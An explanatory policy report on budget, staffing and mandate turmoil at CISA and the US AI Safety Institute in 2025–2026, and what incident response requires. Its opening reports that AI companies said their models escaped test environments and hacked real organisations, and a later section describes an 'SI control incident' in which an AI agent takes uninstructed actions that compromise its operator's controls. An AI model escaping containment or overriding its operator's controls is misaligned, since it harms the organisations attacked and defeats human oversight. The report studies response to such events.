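# Budget and Mandate Volatility at CISA and the US AI Safety Institute in 2025

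## CISA, the AI Safety Institute and what incident response requires

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), is the US government's lead civilian cyber defence agency. The US AI Safety Institute was a much smaller unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory. It tested advanced AI models and developed guidance on them. In 2025, the first year of Donald Trump's second presidency, CISA lost about a third of its staff, and the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the administration now uses "super intelligence" as its term for AI.

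CISA and the AI Safety Institute are executive-hosted bodies, housed in departments whose heads answer to the president. Elections can therefore change their money, leaders and tasks within months. But companies and researchers who report security incidents need a standing incident response function, a permanently staffed service that takes reports, assesses them, coordinates a response and warns others. People in cyber security have long asked whether an executive-hosted body can provide such a service, and the question is newer in AI. It became more pressing in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. The federal guidance that followed in October was voluntary, as Johnson reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*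 (2026).

### CISA

Congress created CISA through the *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act of 2018*, which Trump signed on 16 November that year (White House, 2018). The act renamed and reorganized an existing DHS office, the National Protection and Programs Directorate. Under the act, the agency is led by a director who reports to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The director carries out the secretary's duty to secure federal information systems, coordinates a national effort to protect critical infrastructure such as power, water, telecommunications and banking, and gives the owners of that infrastructure technical help on request.

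CISA's authority over these groups is uneven. A 2014 law requires federal civilian agencies to notify and consult it about security incidents, as CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* explain, but private operators have mostly reported by choice. In 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which will require operators to report a substantial incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. These requirements can't take effect until CISA issues a detailed rule. CISA missed the statutory deadline for that rule and, after a DHS shutdown disrupted the schedule, planned to finalize it in September, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). In November the rule was still awaiting White House review, Mascellino reported in *CISA Expands Incident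 Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). More than four years after Congress passed the law, CISA still relied largely on voluntary reporting from private companies.

The part of CISA that matters most for incident response is the National Cybersecurity and Communications Integration Center (NCCIC), which predates the agency. It has run a round-the-clock watch and response centre since 2009, according to NCCIC's *Our Mission*. Its legal basis, the U.S. Code section *National cybersecurity and communications integration center*, requires it to maintain "cyber hunt and incident response teams" and assist federal and private bodies on request, but leaves any particular act of assistance to the director's "sole and unreviewable discretion". A water company under attack can therefore ask for a team, but it has no right to one and cannot challenge a refusal in court. Congress made the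 function permanent without specifying how many teams there must be or how fast they must arrive, and most of what happened to CISA after January 2025 affected that capacity.

CISA is also only one of several federal agencies that respond to a serious incident. CISA's *NCIRP Update Public Comment Draft* (2025), a proposed revision of the national cyber incident response plan, divides the work into four lines of effort: asset response, threat response, intelligence support and the affected organisation's own response. Asset response, which CISA leads, means helping the victim protect and restore its systems. Threat response means going after the attacker, which is mainly a job for law enforcement.

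### The AI Safety Institute

Congress passed no comparable act for the AI Safety Institute. In November 2023, the Department of Commerce (2023) announced that, at President Biden's direction, it would set up the institute within NIST to support the department's tasks under his new executive order on AI. The institute was to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, work on ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and provide environments for researchers to evaluate risks. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo later named Elizabeth Kelly as its first director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*).

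The institute was small, with an initial budget of $10 million according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a secondary reference page. Much of its expertise was to come from a consortium whose members signed research agreements with NIST and contributed staff time, models, data or facilities, on terms that NIST (2023) set out when it invited applications. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic separately agreed to work with the institute on evaluating their major models. Participation was voluntary, and the institute had no power to compel a developer to hand over a model or disclose an accident. In June 2026 a House committee was still advancing a bill to put the AI centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

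The institute evaluated models and set guidance, but neither it nor its successors have been an incident response centre. NIST's page on the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the unit as industry's primary point of contact in government for testing and collaborative research. The page lists voluntary agreements, evaluations and standards work, but not taking in incident reports or sending out responders.

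The AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, belongs beside CISA because AI developers already deal with it, which makes it an obvious candidate to host a response function for AI, and because the government has said it wants such a function in some form. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for adding AI to existing incident response doctrine, with NIST and CAISI in a leading role. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) presented that passage to a NIST workshop in May 2026, which more than 400 people attended. The resulting report, which NIST announced in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), left clarifying responsibilities among developers, deployers and users to future work.

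The October guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), is more concrete. CAISSI wrote it with CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA). The ninth of its ten practices is "Notify Government". It also defines a new kind of event, the "SI control incident", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cyber incident, and the harm may be an unauthorised payment with no break-in. CISA's statutory functions concern cyber threats and vulnerabilities, so they fit such a case poorly, while the AI centre has the relevant contacts but no response teams.

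### What a response function does

The slides for NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguish three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments. Incident reporting is formally notifying a designated authority of a particular event, and incident response is dealing with that event. An organization can be good at sharing information and still have nobody available to respond to an incident.

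Suppose an engineer at a regional water company notices strange logins to the pump controls, made through a remote access product that many other utilities use. To report them, the engineer needs to know in advance whom to call, the address or telephone number has to work, and someone has to be on duty at night. The law provides for CISA's centre to designate a contact for outside organisations, as far as practicable, but a designation does little good if the people behind it keep changing. After the cuts, an anonymous industry source said in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* that partners found it harder to know with whom to share threat intelligence. The source spoke for only one part of industry.

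Next the centre has to confirm the report, since the logins may be an attack or a contractor working late. Analysts ask for logs, compare them with known techniques and may send a team. The centre needs a secure channel for the evidence and staff who understand industrial control systems. It also has to promise confidentiality, because the logs may expose the company's customers, defences and mistakes. The U.S. Code section obliges the centre to safeguard such information against unauthorised disclosure. But the company cannot take its evidence back after sharing it, so it has to trust future officials as well as the current ones.

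Several reports will usually be open at once, and someone must rank them. One compromised pump station may matter less than a failed login at a company that supplies five hundred others. Under the law the centre should set priorities by level of risk, but an analyst needs something to compare a case with to judge its risk. *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that CISA revised its reporting form in November 2026 to cut duplicate questions and help analysts prioritise reports and find attacks that might be linked. CISA now also asks for detail based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Analysts can link two attacks only if they have both reports in a comparable format, so the earlier report must survive any reorganisation in between.

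To fix the flaw, the maker of the remote access product has to write a patch, preferably before the flaw becomes public, and the water company needs a way to keep pumping in the meantime. Much of this coordination depends on personal contacts, since a responder who knows the vendor's security team can reach it in an hour. Sometimes the responder can't tell who owns a vulnerable machine. Congress gave CISA's director a narrow subpoena power for such cases, which covers information needed to identify the owner, for no more than 20 devices or systems at a time. The director has seven days after receiving the information to notify the owner. The AI centre has never had such a power.

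Then the centre warns other users of the product. The warning must include enough technical detail for them to find the same intruder, but nothing that would identify the water company. It helps only if it reaches the right people and they believe it, so distribution lists and a record of accurate past warnings matter as much as the text. A shared name for the flaw also helps. The CVE programme (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which the non-profit MITRE runs under a CISA contract, assigns flaws numbers that vendors, researchers and governments all use.

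The last task is record-keeping. CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) give civilian agencies a standard procedure that includes identifying, remediating and recovering from incidents, and tracking successful mitigations. With good records, an analyst can recognise the same intruder two years later or discover that a fix failed. A database can remain in use after the people who built it leave, but their knowledge of which old cases matter and what the centre promised to whom tends to leave with them.

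### How political turnover reaches these bodies

A new administration, or a new secretary within one, can affect this work by five main routes.

Congress must appropriate funds for a body separately from the law that authorises it, usually each year, after the president has proposed a figure. That proposal can unsettle the body's staff even if Congress later rejects it. If no appropriation is in force, the government sends non-exempt staff home.

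An agency can also keep its budget but lose staff through buyouts, dismissals, transfers or a hiring freeze. The 2018 act offers little protection against this because it requires the secretary to provide CISA with analysts of "appropriate expertise and experience" but sets no minimum number.

The two bodies differ most in their mandates. Because the AI Safety Institute began as a departmental response to an executive order, a later commerce secretary could rename and redirect it without asking Congress. CISA's core tasks are in statute, and only Congress can repeal them. Yet the homeland security secretary may delegate further duties to CISA's director, and may move certain functions within the agency after certifying the need to congressional committees and giving 60 days' public notice. A statutory task can also be delayed if the executive branch has not finished the regulation it depends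 on, as with the reporting rule.

The 2018 act gives CISA's director no fixed term. If the president dismisses the director, or does not find a successor the Senate will confirm, an acting head runs the agency.

Changes to contracts and laws outside an incident response centre can also disrupt its work. CISA depends on MITRE for the CVE programme. It also depends on the 2015 information-sharing law, which protects companies legally when they share cyber threat data and needs periodic renewal. Geller reported in *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (2026) that associations of infrastructure operators were asking Congress in November 2026 to extend the law for ten years. If such a law lapses, even a fully staffed centre may receive less data, because company lawyers advise against sending anything.

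### The quarrel over CISA before 2025

CISA had enemies by January 2025, for a reason that had little to do with incident response. The agency helps state and local officials secure elections. On 12 November 2020, nine days after the presidential vote, it published a joint statement by federal, state and industry election officials that called the election the most secure in American history. Trump was then claiming that the election had been stolen. *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) recounts that CISA's first director, Christopher Krebs, publicly rejected such claims and that Trump dismissed him. A source familiar with Trump's thinking told Axios that the president still connects the agency's name with Krebs and the 2020 election rather than with chemical plants or telecom networks.

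A second dispute concerned misinformation. Around the 2020 election, CISA staff forwarded to social media companies posts that election officials considered false. CISA's defenders said the agency only passed the posts along and the platforms made their own decisions. Critics considered this indirect censorship, and in 2023 Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee published a report accusing the agency of colluding with technology companies. Missouri and Louisiana had already sued the Biden administration over its contacts with the platforms, and in October 2023 a federal appeals court extended an injunction in the case to CISA. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2024, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether officials had broken the law.

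Axios noted that some experts also doubted how much CISA had done for critical infrastructure even before the cuts, and that criticism deserves separate consideration. But the election dispute gave the incoming administration a grievance against the whole agency. The staff who answered calls from water companies worked under the same director and secretary as those who had forwarded the posts.

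## Budgets: requests, appropriations and shutdowns

Congress funds CISA each year through the Homeland Security appropriations bill. It funds the AI centre through NIST's budget, which is part of the bill for the Commerce and Justice departments and several science agencies. The federal fiscal year starts on 1 October and is named for the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2026 ran from October 2025 to September 2026.

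### How money reaches an agency

The budget process begins with the president's request, which is due in early February. The request has no legal force, but each agency publishes a detailed justification with it, listing the posts and programmes the administration wants to keep. Employees can therefore see whether the administration wants to keep their office. The request can come late. The one for fiscal 2027 appeared on 3 April 2026, when DHS still had no full budget for fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026).

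The House and Senate appropriations committees then write their own bills, and the two chambers have to agree on one text. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the FY2026 DHS Budget Request* gives the statutory timetable, under which the House should finish all its annual appropriations bills by 30 June. In 2025, the House committee approved the Homeland Security bill on 24 June by 36 votes to 27, but the Senate committee never took up a version (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The full House did not pass a Homeland Security bill until 22 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year.

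If Congress hasn't passed a new appropriations law by the start of October, it can pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap that generally keeps money flowing at the existing rate. This lets the agency avoid a shutdown, but its managers hesitate to hire or sign long contracts when they don't know what their budget will be in three months.

A stopgap can also loosen Congress's control over how money is spent. In March 2025 Congress used one to fund DHS for the rest of fiscal 2025, only the second full year the department had spent under such a measure. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), appropriations acts normally come with a report that sets out how the department should divide the money among its programmes, but a full-year stopgap does not. CISA lost hundreds of staff in a year when Congress had not cut its appropriation but had given DHS unusually little direction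 on how to use it.

After Congress passes an appropriation, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) releases the money in portions and can attach conditions. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits the president's power to withhold funds. The president may ask Congress to cancel an appropriation, and may withhold the money for up to 45 days of congressional session while Congress considers the proposal.

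Agencies can also spend slowly. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, another part of DHS, planned to commit $7.69 billion in multi-year grant money in fiscal 2026. By the end of April, seven months into the year, it had committed $875 million, according to the Congressional Research Service. Similarly, Congress can fund a post, but the department decides whether to fill it.

### The fiscal 2026 request

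The administration outlined its fiscal 2026 budget in early May 2025 and published the details on 30 May. It proposed cutting CISA's funding by about $495 million, or 17%, from $2.87 billion to $2.38 billion. Some reports gave the cut as $420 million, but that figure covered only operating money, according to a correction to Defense One's *2026 budget proposal would axe one-third of CISA workforce* (2025). Funded positions would have fallen from 3,732 to 2,649, according to Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1000 positions* (2025), and full-time equivalents from 3,292 to 2,324.

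The largest proposed cut in a programme breakdown by the trade publication MeriTalk was $132 million from CISA's internal support services. The National Risk Management Center, which analyses threats to critical infrastructure, would have lost $70 million, and cyber defence education and training $45 million. The administration also wanted to cut $14 million from the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which CISA and private companies coordinate their defences. In stakeholder engagement, it proposed closing the offices that managed advisory councils, relations with outside partners and international contacts. Companies that report incidents often know CISA through staff in offices like these.

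The budget request would have eliminated the election security programme, with its 14 positions and $39.6 million. CISA had already ended that work in March, before Congress received the request. Despite the political quarrel over elections, the programme accounted for only 8% of the proposed saving and about 1% of the positions to be cut.

The cuts also fell unevenly across CISA's divisions. ExecutiveGov reported that the cybersecurity division would shrink by 16%, from 1,267 positions to 1,063. The integrated operations division, which includes the agency's regional staff, would shrink by 40%, from 827 to 500. Regional staff visit places like water companies and county governments, so the plan protected CISA's technical core better than its contacts outside Washington.

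Hundreds of the 1,083 positions removed in the request were funded but vacant. Another 178 belonged to a chemical security programme whose legal authority Congress had let expire in July 2023. The administration could reasonably argue that cutting these posts did not weaken incident response, but it could not say the same of cutting positions in the cybersecurity division and the regions.

### What Congress enacted

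Some Republicans were uneasy about the request too. Andrew Garbarino, who chaired the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, told Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem that he was concerned about cutting staff while threats were growing. Negotiators from both chambers agreed in January 2026 on $2.6 billion for CISA, including $20 million to fill critical positions, according to Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026).

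A dispute over immigration enforcement delayed the agreement, and Trump did not sign the *Homeland Security and Further Additional Continuing Appropriations Act, 2026* until 30 April. The table gives CISA's annual funding at each stage, using figures from the Congressional Research Service and the budget documents.

| | Status | Funding ($ million) | Difference from fiscal 2025 | Funded positions |
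|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 | Enacted | 2,873 | | 3,732 |
| Fiscal 2026 | Proposed | 2,378 | −495 (17%) | 2,649 |
| Fiscal 2026 | Enacted | 2,605 | −268 (9%) | Not yet available |
| Fiscal 2027 | Proposed | 2,487 | −386 (13%) | 2,865 |

Congress cut CISA's budget by more than a quarter of a billion dollars in one year, a little over half of the cut the administration had requested. The $495 million cut that many articles quote was a proposal that never became law.

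Congress also tried to protect CISA's workforce. The explanatory statement accompanying the January agreement directed the agency to maintain the staffing that the act funded and to keep enough people for its statutory missions, as Nextgov/FCW's *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain ‘sufficient’ staffing levels* (2026) reported. Agencies usually follow such statements because the same committees write the next year's bill. But the statement is not a statute, and what counts as "sufficient" staffing is open to dispute.

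CISA's staffing was already far below the funded level when the act took effect. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin, who succeeded Noem, said the fiscal 2026 budget could support up to 3,400 CISA employees, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *DHS Budget Targets Cyber Workforce, Counter-Drone Capabilities*. He said the agency might need fewer if private partners did more. CISA employed 2,285 people at the end of March. Congress had therefore funded as many as 1,100 more employees than CISA had, with only five months of the fiscal year left to recruit them.

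### The fiscal 2027 request and the December deadline

The administration proposed another cut to CISA's budget for fiscal 2027, but sources differ on its size. CyberScoop's *Trump budget proposal would cut hundreds of millions more from CISA* (2026) reported that an OMB summary put the cut at $707 million. Another budget document put it at $361 million. SC Media's *CISA to get significant budget cuts under Trump’s fiscal 2027 budget* suggested that the two figures might use different baselines, since DHS had no settled budget for fiscal 2026 at the time. Cybersecurity Dive reported a cut of $386 million, based on CISA's own budget justification.

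The request for CISA was $2,487 million, which is $386 million below the fiscal 2025 level and $118 million below what Congress enacted for fiscal 2026. Neither difference matches the $707 million figure. A cut of that size would have required a starting budget of nearly $3.2 billion, well above CISA's funding in either year.

Part of the explanation may be that the administration wanted to close a DHS office that counters weapons of mass destruction and move much of its work into CISA. Money for that work would have raised CISA's total without paying for any cyber defence, so CISA's existing programmes would have lost more than $386 million. Congress instead divided the office's work among other parts of DHS, in an act that Trump signed 27 days after the request.

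According to MeriTalk, OMB said the cut would refocus CISA on its core mission and repeated the accusation that the agency had concentrated on censorship. But the proposed cuts went well beyond work on elections and misinformation. Cybersecurity Dive found that the proposal would also end CISA's work on chemical plant safety, reduce its nationwide force of security advisers and cut training support for infrastructure operators.

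Clark and Mannix (2026) wrote in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* that the proposal could require 900 more layoffs, but the staffing figures do not support that many. The administration asked for 867 fewer positions than in fiscal 2025, which would leave 2,865, or 580 more than the number of people CISA employed in March. CISA could reach that level without dismissing anyone, although closing particular programmes would still put some of their staff out of work. The larger effect would be to make much of the earlier reduction permanent, because CISA could no longer refill the posts.

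None of this had become law by early December 2026. The House committee began considering its Homeland bill in June (House Appropriations Committee, *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Labor, Health and Human Services*, 2026). The House passed a stopgap spending bill on 1 September (Heckman, *Shutdown threat lifted as House passes stopgap spending bill*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the texts of its Homeland and Commerce bills on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year they would fund.

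The stopgap expires on 11 December. Neither chamber had finished the twelve annual bills by the end of November, and senators expected another stopgap into February or March, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). The White House had suggested that it run to 31 March. Under such an extension, CISA would probably keep spending at about the fiscal 2026 rate, and its managers would go half of fiscal 2027 without knowing the year's budget. If Congress misses the deadline, CISA and the AI centre will lose their funding authority.

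### Reconciling the workforce figures

Reports put the fall in CISA's staff at 29%, 31%, a third or nearly 40%. All of these figures are defensible because they measure different things. A position is a post the budget allows, filled or not. A full-time equivalent is a year of full-time work, so two people who each work for six months count as one. Headcount is the number of people on the payroll on a given day.

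| What the figure counts | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions, fiscal 2026 request | 3,732 | 2,649 | 29.0% |
| Full-time equivalents, fiscal 2026 request | 3,292 | 2,324 | 29.4% |
| Positions, fiscal 2027 request | 3,732 | 2,865 | 23.2% |
| Full-time equivalents, fiscal 2027 request | 3,294 | 2,528 | 23.3% |
| Headcount, January 2025 to early 2026 | about 3,400 | 2,341 | 31% |
| Official headcount, September 2024 to March 2026 | 3,395 | 2,285 | 32.7% |

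The first four rows describe proposals, while the last two count people who had left. The press rounds the fall in headcount to a third, which is fair. MeriTalk was less accurate when it wrote that 29% of the workforce would go, because it treated the 3,732 positions of fiscal 2025 as employees. CISA had more than 300 vacancies, so fewer people would have lost their jobs than the number of positions abolished.

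The proposed cuts and the departures also overlapped. When the fiscal 2026 budget request came out, Defense One could not tell whether the proposed cuts already included people who had accepted offers to leave. Adding the proposed loss of 1,083 positions to the roughly 1,000 departures would therefore count many jobs twice.

Nearly 1,000 people had left or agreed to leave by the autumn of 2025, but the official headcount showed only a modest fall, to 3,178, by the end of September, followed by a drop of almost 900 in six months. Many of those leaving had taken deferred resignation, under which they stopped working but stayed on the payroll until the fiscal year ended, and they probably account for much of the later drop. For incident response, the date they stopped working matters more than the date they left the payroll, because people on deferred resignation do not answer reports.

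The figure of nearly 40% dates from the spring of 2025, when people familiar with the administration's plans expected about 1,300 of CISA's 3,400 staff, or 38%, to leave. An unrelated 38% figure began circulating in 2026 for the share of CISA's staff who kept working during a shutdown.

### Lapses in appropriations

During a lapse in appropriations, the Antideficiency Act forbids most government work. The main exception covers emergencies that threaten human life or property. Managers therefore decide in advance who will keep working, and they furlough everyone else. Those who keep working are not paid until the lapse ends. An agency keeps its official headcount but operates for days or weeks with only a fraction of its staff.

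The first funding lapse of fiscal 2026 ran from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and affected much of the government. Only about a third of CISA's employees kept working, according to *Federal shutdown deals blow to already hobbled cybersecurity agency* (Forno, 2025). The 2015 information-sharing law expired at the same time.

DHS lost its funding again for 76 days, from 14 February to 30 April 2026. Democrats in Congress refused to fund Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the Border Patrol unless Congress also changed how those agencies enforced immigration law, as Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Spending Laws Finally Complete* (2026) explains. The dispute was not about cyber security, but CISA's funding was in the same bill. The lapse did not affect the AI centre, which is in the Commerce Department, because the dispute concerned only DHS.

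According to unconfirmed figures, CISA kept 888 of its 2,341 employees at work during the February lapse. The total is plausible because it is close to the official headcount for March. If the 888 figure is also right, 38% of the staff stayed on duty, somewhat more than in the autumn. The furloughed staff still had jobs to return to, though some readers have mistaken the furloughs for a permanent cut to 38% of CISA's former size. The 888 people would be only about a quarter of the workforce CISA had in January 2025.

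ICE was far less exposed to the funding lapse than CISA. In July 2025, Congress had given seven parts of DHS $191 billion, nearly all of it available until 2029. ICE received $74.85 billion of this and CISA none. The Congressional Research Service found that between September 2025 and March 2026, ICE's staff grew from 22,799 to 30,102, while CISA's shrank by more than a quarter.

Together, the two lapses left CISA without an appropriation for 119 of the first 212 days of fiscal 2026, or 56% of the time. Unlike an ordinary budget cut, the lapses did not reflect any official's decision that the country needed less cyber defence, and a lapse can affect even an agency that both parties support.

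The law allows urgent response to continue during a shutdown, so a report from a water company under attack should still reach an analyst. Work that can be delayed without immediate danger to anyone generally stops, including much of the training, planning and rule-writing. A furlough may also remove some of the people who use one company's report to warn the others. Forno proposed that Congress exempt security agencies from shutdowns or fund them for two years at a time.

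### The AI centre's budget

The AI centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Britain therefore spends roughly $80 million, despite having a much smaller AI industry. The comparison is a better guide to how much testing and research the two bodies can do than to their capacity for incident response. The $20 million that Congress set aside for critical hiring at CISA was twice the AI centre's annual budget.

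The centre's funding has been more stable than CISA's. The centre started with $10 million and still has the same amount, after two name changes and large advances in AI capability, but that sum buys less each year. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year, including benefits and overheads, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. At that price, a $2 million cut would eliminate eight jobs, a fifth of the staff.

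Such a cut would be hard to notice in the budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* gives the bill's total as $81.06 billion, which is about 8,000 times what the centre receives. CISA has its own accounts, and members of Congress noticed when the administration tried to shrink them. The AI centre's money is part of NIST's budget, where officials have more freedom to move funds between activities. The centre could also lose money if NIST's budget is cut. The administration's fiscal 2027 request would cut both NIST and CISA, MeriTalk reported, and NIST's managers would then have to choose which programmes to reduce.

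A small budget is as easy to increase as to cut. Congress could double the centre's funding with less than 4% of the $268 million it cut from CISA's budget in fiscal 2026, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money. But an increase that depends on a few interested officials can disappear when they leave, unless Congress writes the amount into law.

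## Staffing: how CISA lost about a third of its people

CISA lost nearly 1,000 people in 2025, before either chamber of Congress had voted to cut its budget. It had 3,387 employees before Trump's inauguration and 2,389 in mid-December, according to a staffing chart that Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, put into the record of a hearing on 21 January 2026 (CyberScoop, *Lawmakers probe CISA leader over staffing decisions*, 2026). The full House passed its Homeland Security bill the day after the hearing.

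CISA's appropriation did not protect these jobs, because managers could leave funded posts empty and deferred resignation let them use the money to pay people to stop working. *Administration's Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency*, from the left-leaning think tank CBPP, argues that the administration spent money meant for running federal programmes on incentives to resign, probably unlawfully in many cases.

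People left by several routes, and each affected a different part of the workforce.

| Route | Date | People | Most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal of probationary staff | February 2025 | More than 130 | Recent recruits, and staff recently promoted or transferred |
| Deferred resignation, buyouts and early retirement | February to May 2025 | About 774 | Staff near retirement or with other job prospects |
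| Cancelled contracts | By April 2025 | At least 75 in threat hunting | Contractors, who are not in the headcount |
| Forced reassignment | During 2025 | 65 to 70 | Election staff first, then people across the agency |
| Layoff notices | October 2025 | At least 54 | Staff who dealt with outside partners |

The rows overlap, because some of the dismissed probationary staff had already accepted deferred resignation.

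### Probationary staff and the courts

New federal employees serve a probationary period in which an agency can dismiss them more easily than permanent staff. In mid-February 2025, CISA dismissed more than 130 probationary employees, over 4% of its workforce. According to CBS News' *Fired CISA probationary employees to be reinstated after U.S. judge's order*, a form email told them that their skills did not fit the agency's current needs. A DHS spokesperson told NOTUS that managers had identified probationary staff who were not critical to the mission. But those dismissed included threat hunters, who search networks for hidden intruders, as well as incident responders and analysts with top-secret clearances. According to Bhakta, they also included members of the red teams, who simulate attacks to find weaknesses.

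Probationary status was a poor guide to experience. Many of the dismissed staff were on probation only because they had recently been promoted or had moved from another federal agency, sources told NOTUS. Others had been hired through the Cyber Talent Management System, a special programme ordered by Congress that took more than seven years to set up. CISA had used it to compete with private employers for skilled people. A dismissed human resources employee told CBS News that his managers had earlier asked him to compile a list of probationary staff.

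Rob Joyce, a former senior NSA official, told lawmakers that the agency put talented recruits through intensive training, and warned that dismissing probationary staff would "destroy a pipeline of top talent" (Krebs on Security, 2025).

On 13 March a federal judge in Maryland, James Bredar, ordered 18 agencies to reinstate the probationary staff they had dismissed en masse. The agencies had until 17 March to return people to their jobs or put them on paid leave, and CISA chose paid leave. Several of the dismissed staff had already been told to return their laptops, and the agency posted a notice asking anyone who thought the order covered them to get in touch. Most other agencies also used paid leave, citing the "burdens" of rehiring, according to States Newsroom (2025). An appeals court suspended the judge's follow-up order in April. The litigation temporarily restored salaries but did little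 for CISA's capacity to respond to incidents.

### Resignations, buyouts and early retirement

In early February, CISA employees learned that they might qualify for the government's first deferred resignation offer (Michigan Public, 2025). A larger round followed in April under what DHS called its Workforce Transition Program. A 7 April memo added early retirement and, for some roles, a lump sum of up to $25,000. Staff had until 14 April to decide, according to *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* (Temple-Raston and Smalley, 2025).

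Employees and others familiar with the numbers told Cybersecurity Dive that more than 600 people, and perhaps nearly 700, left in the April round. A source told Axios that about 774 people in total had taken buyouts or early retirement (*Another round of layoffs hits cyber defense agency*, 2025). If that is right, these departures account for more than three-quarters of CISA's net staff loss by December.

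Employees had to decide whether to take the offer with little idea of what would happen to those who stayed. At staff meetings, CISA's leaders either said they did not know the plan for the workforce or declined to answer, according to Federal News Network's *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* (2025). The detailed budget request did not come out until 30 May, the day dozens of employees who had taken the offer handed in their badges.

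Such an offer appeals most to people who are close to a pension or can easily find work elsewhere. In cybersecurity, that includes many of the most capable staff, because private companies typically pay more than the government. Fourteen senior leaders resigned, including the heads of several operational and regional divisions. Mark Montgomery, who directs the cyber policy group Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, said people had left "randomly from different jobs" and compared the result to a jailbreak.

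How freely they left is disputed. Representative James Walkinshaw, a Democrat from Virginia, said at the January hearing that employees had been "bullied into quitting". Those who turned down the April offer risked being laid off. Axios' *CISA braces for deep staffing cuts* (2025) reported that the administration planned to make the offer first and then decide on layoffs based on how many people accepted.

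The plan reported that month was to cut about 1,300 people. A source told Temple-Raston and Smalley that this meant about half of the full-time staff and 40% of contractors, but half of CISA's employees would have been about 1,700 people, more than the reported total. By early June roughly 1,000 people, about three-quarters of the target, had left or were on leave, mainly because CISA had induced them to go. Several employees thought the agency might no longer need layoffs.

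The plan was expected to cut heavily from the National Risk Management Center and the Stakeholder Engagement Division, which coordinates with companies and other outside partners. It was expected to shrink threat hunting but keep it. The actual departures did not follow these priorities. Managers had much less control over which teams lost people under a voluntary offer.

CISA also lost contractors, who had no choice about leaving. An industry source told Axios in April that the cuts included 75 contract staff who worked on threat hunting. Cybersecurity Dive reported that many other contractors stopped working for CISA after it abruptly cancelled their contracts. Official headcounts exclude contractors, so the one-third drop in employees understates how much working capacity CISA lost.

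### Reassignments and the October layoffs

DHS also moved CISA employees to other parts of the department through what it calls management-directed reassignments. Cybersecurity Dive reported that recipients had seven days to respond and could lose their jobs if they refused. Many of the new posts were far away. One person quit after being ordered to move to Alaska, and an official who knew some of those affected thought the purpose was to make people leave without firing them. DHS said that it routinely aligned staff with its priorities and would pay for moves of more than 50 miles.

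The first orders went to the election security team, whose members were already on leave. Later orders went to people with no connection to that dispute, including the agency's chief meteorologist. Mona Harrington, who led the National Risk Management Center, went to the Federal Protective Service, which guards federal buildings. An anonymous official, the only source for this account, said DHS told a ransomware specialist to move to the Federal Emergency Management Agency or resign because of his association with Jen Easterly, CISA's director under Biden.

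The documented number of CISA cyber staff sent to immigration enforcement is small, although some accounts give the impression that it was large. The December staffing chart shows 65 people moved out of CISA and 27 moved in. According to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA's acting chief says 70 staff were reassigned to other DHS offices* (2026), Madhu Gottumukkala, then the acting director, told House appropriators in February 2026 that about 70 had left, more than 30 had arrived, and only a "handful" had gone to ICE. In January he had said that no such reassignments happened during his tenure. The counts may not include people who resigned after receiving a reassignment order.

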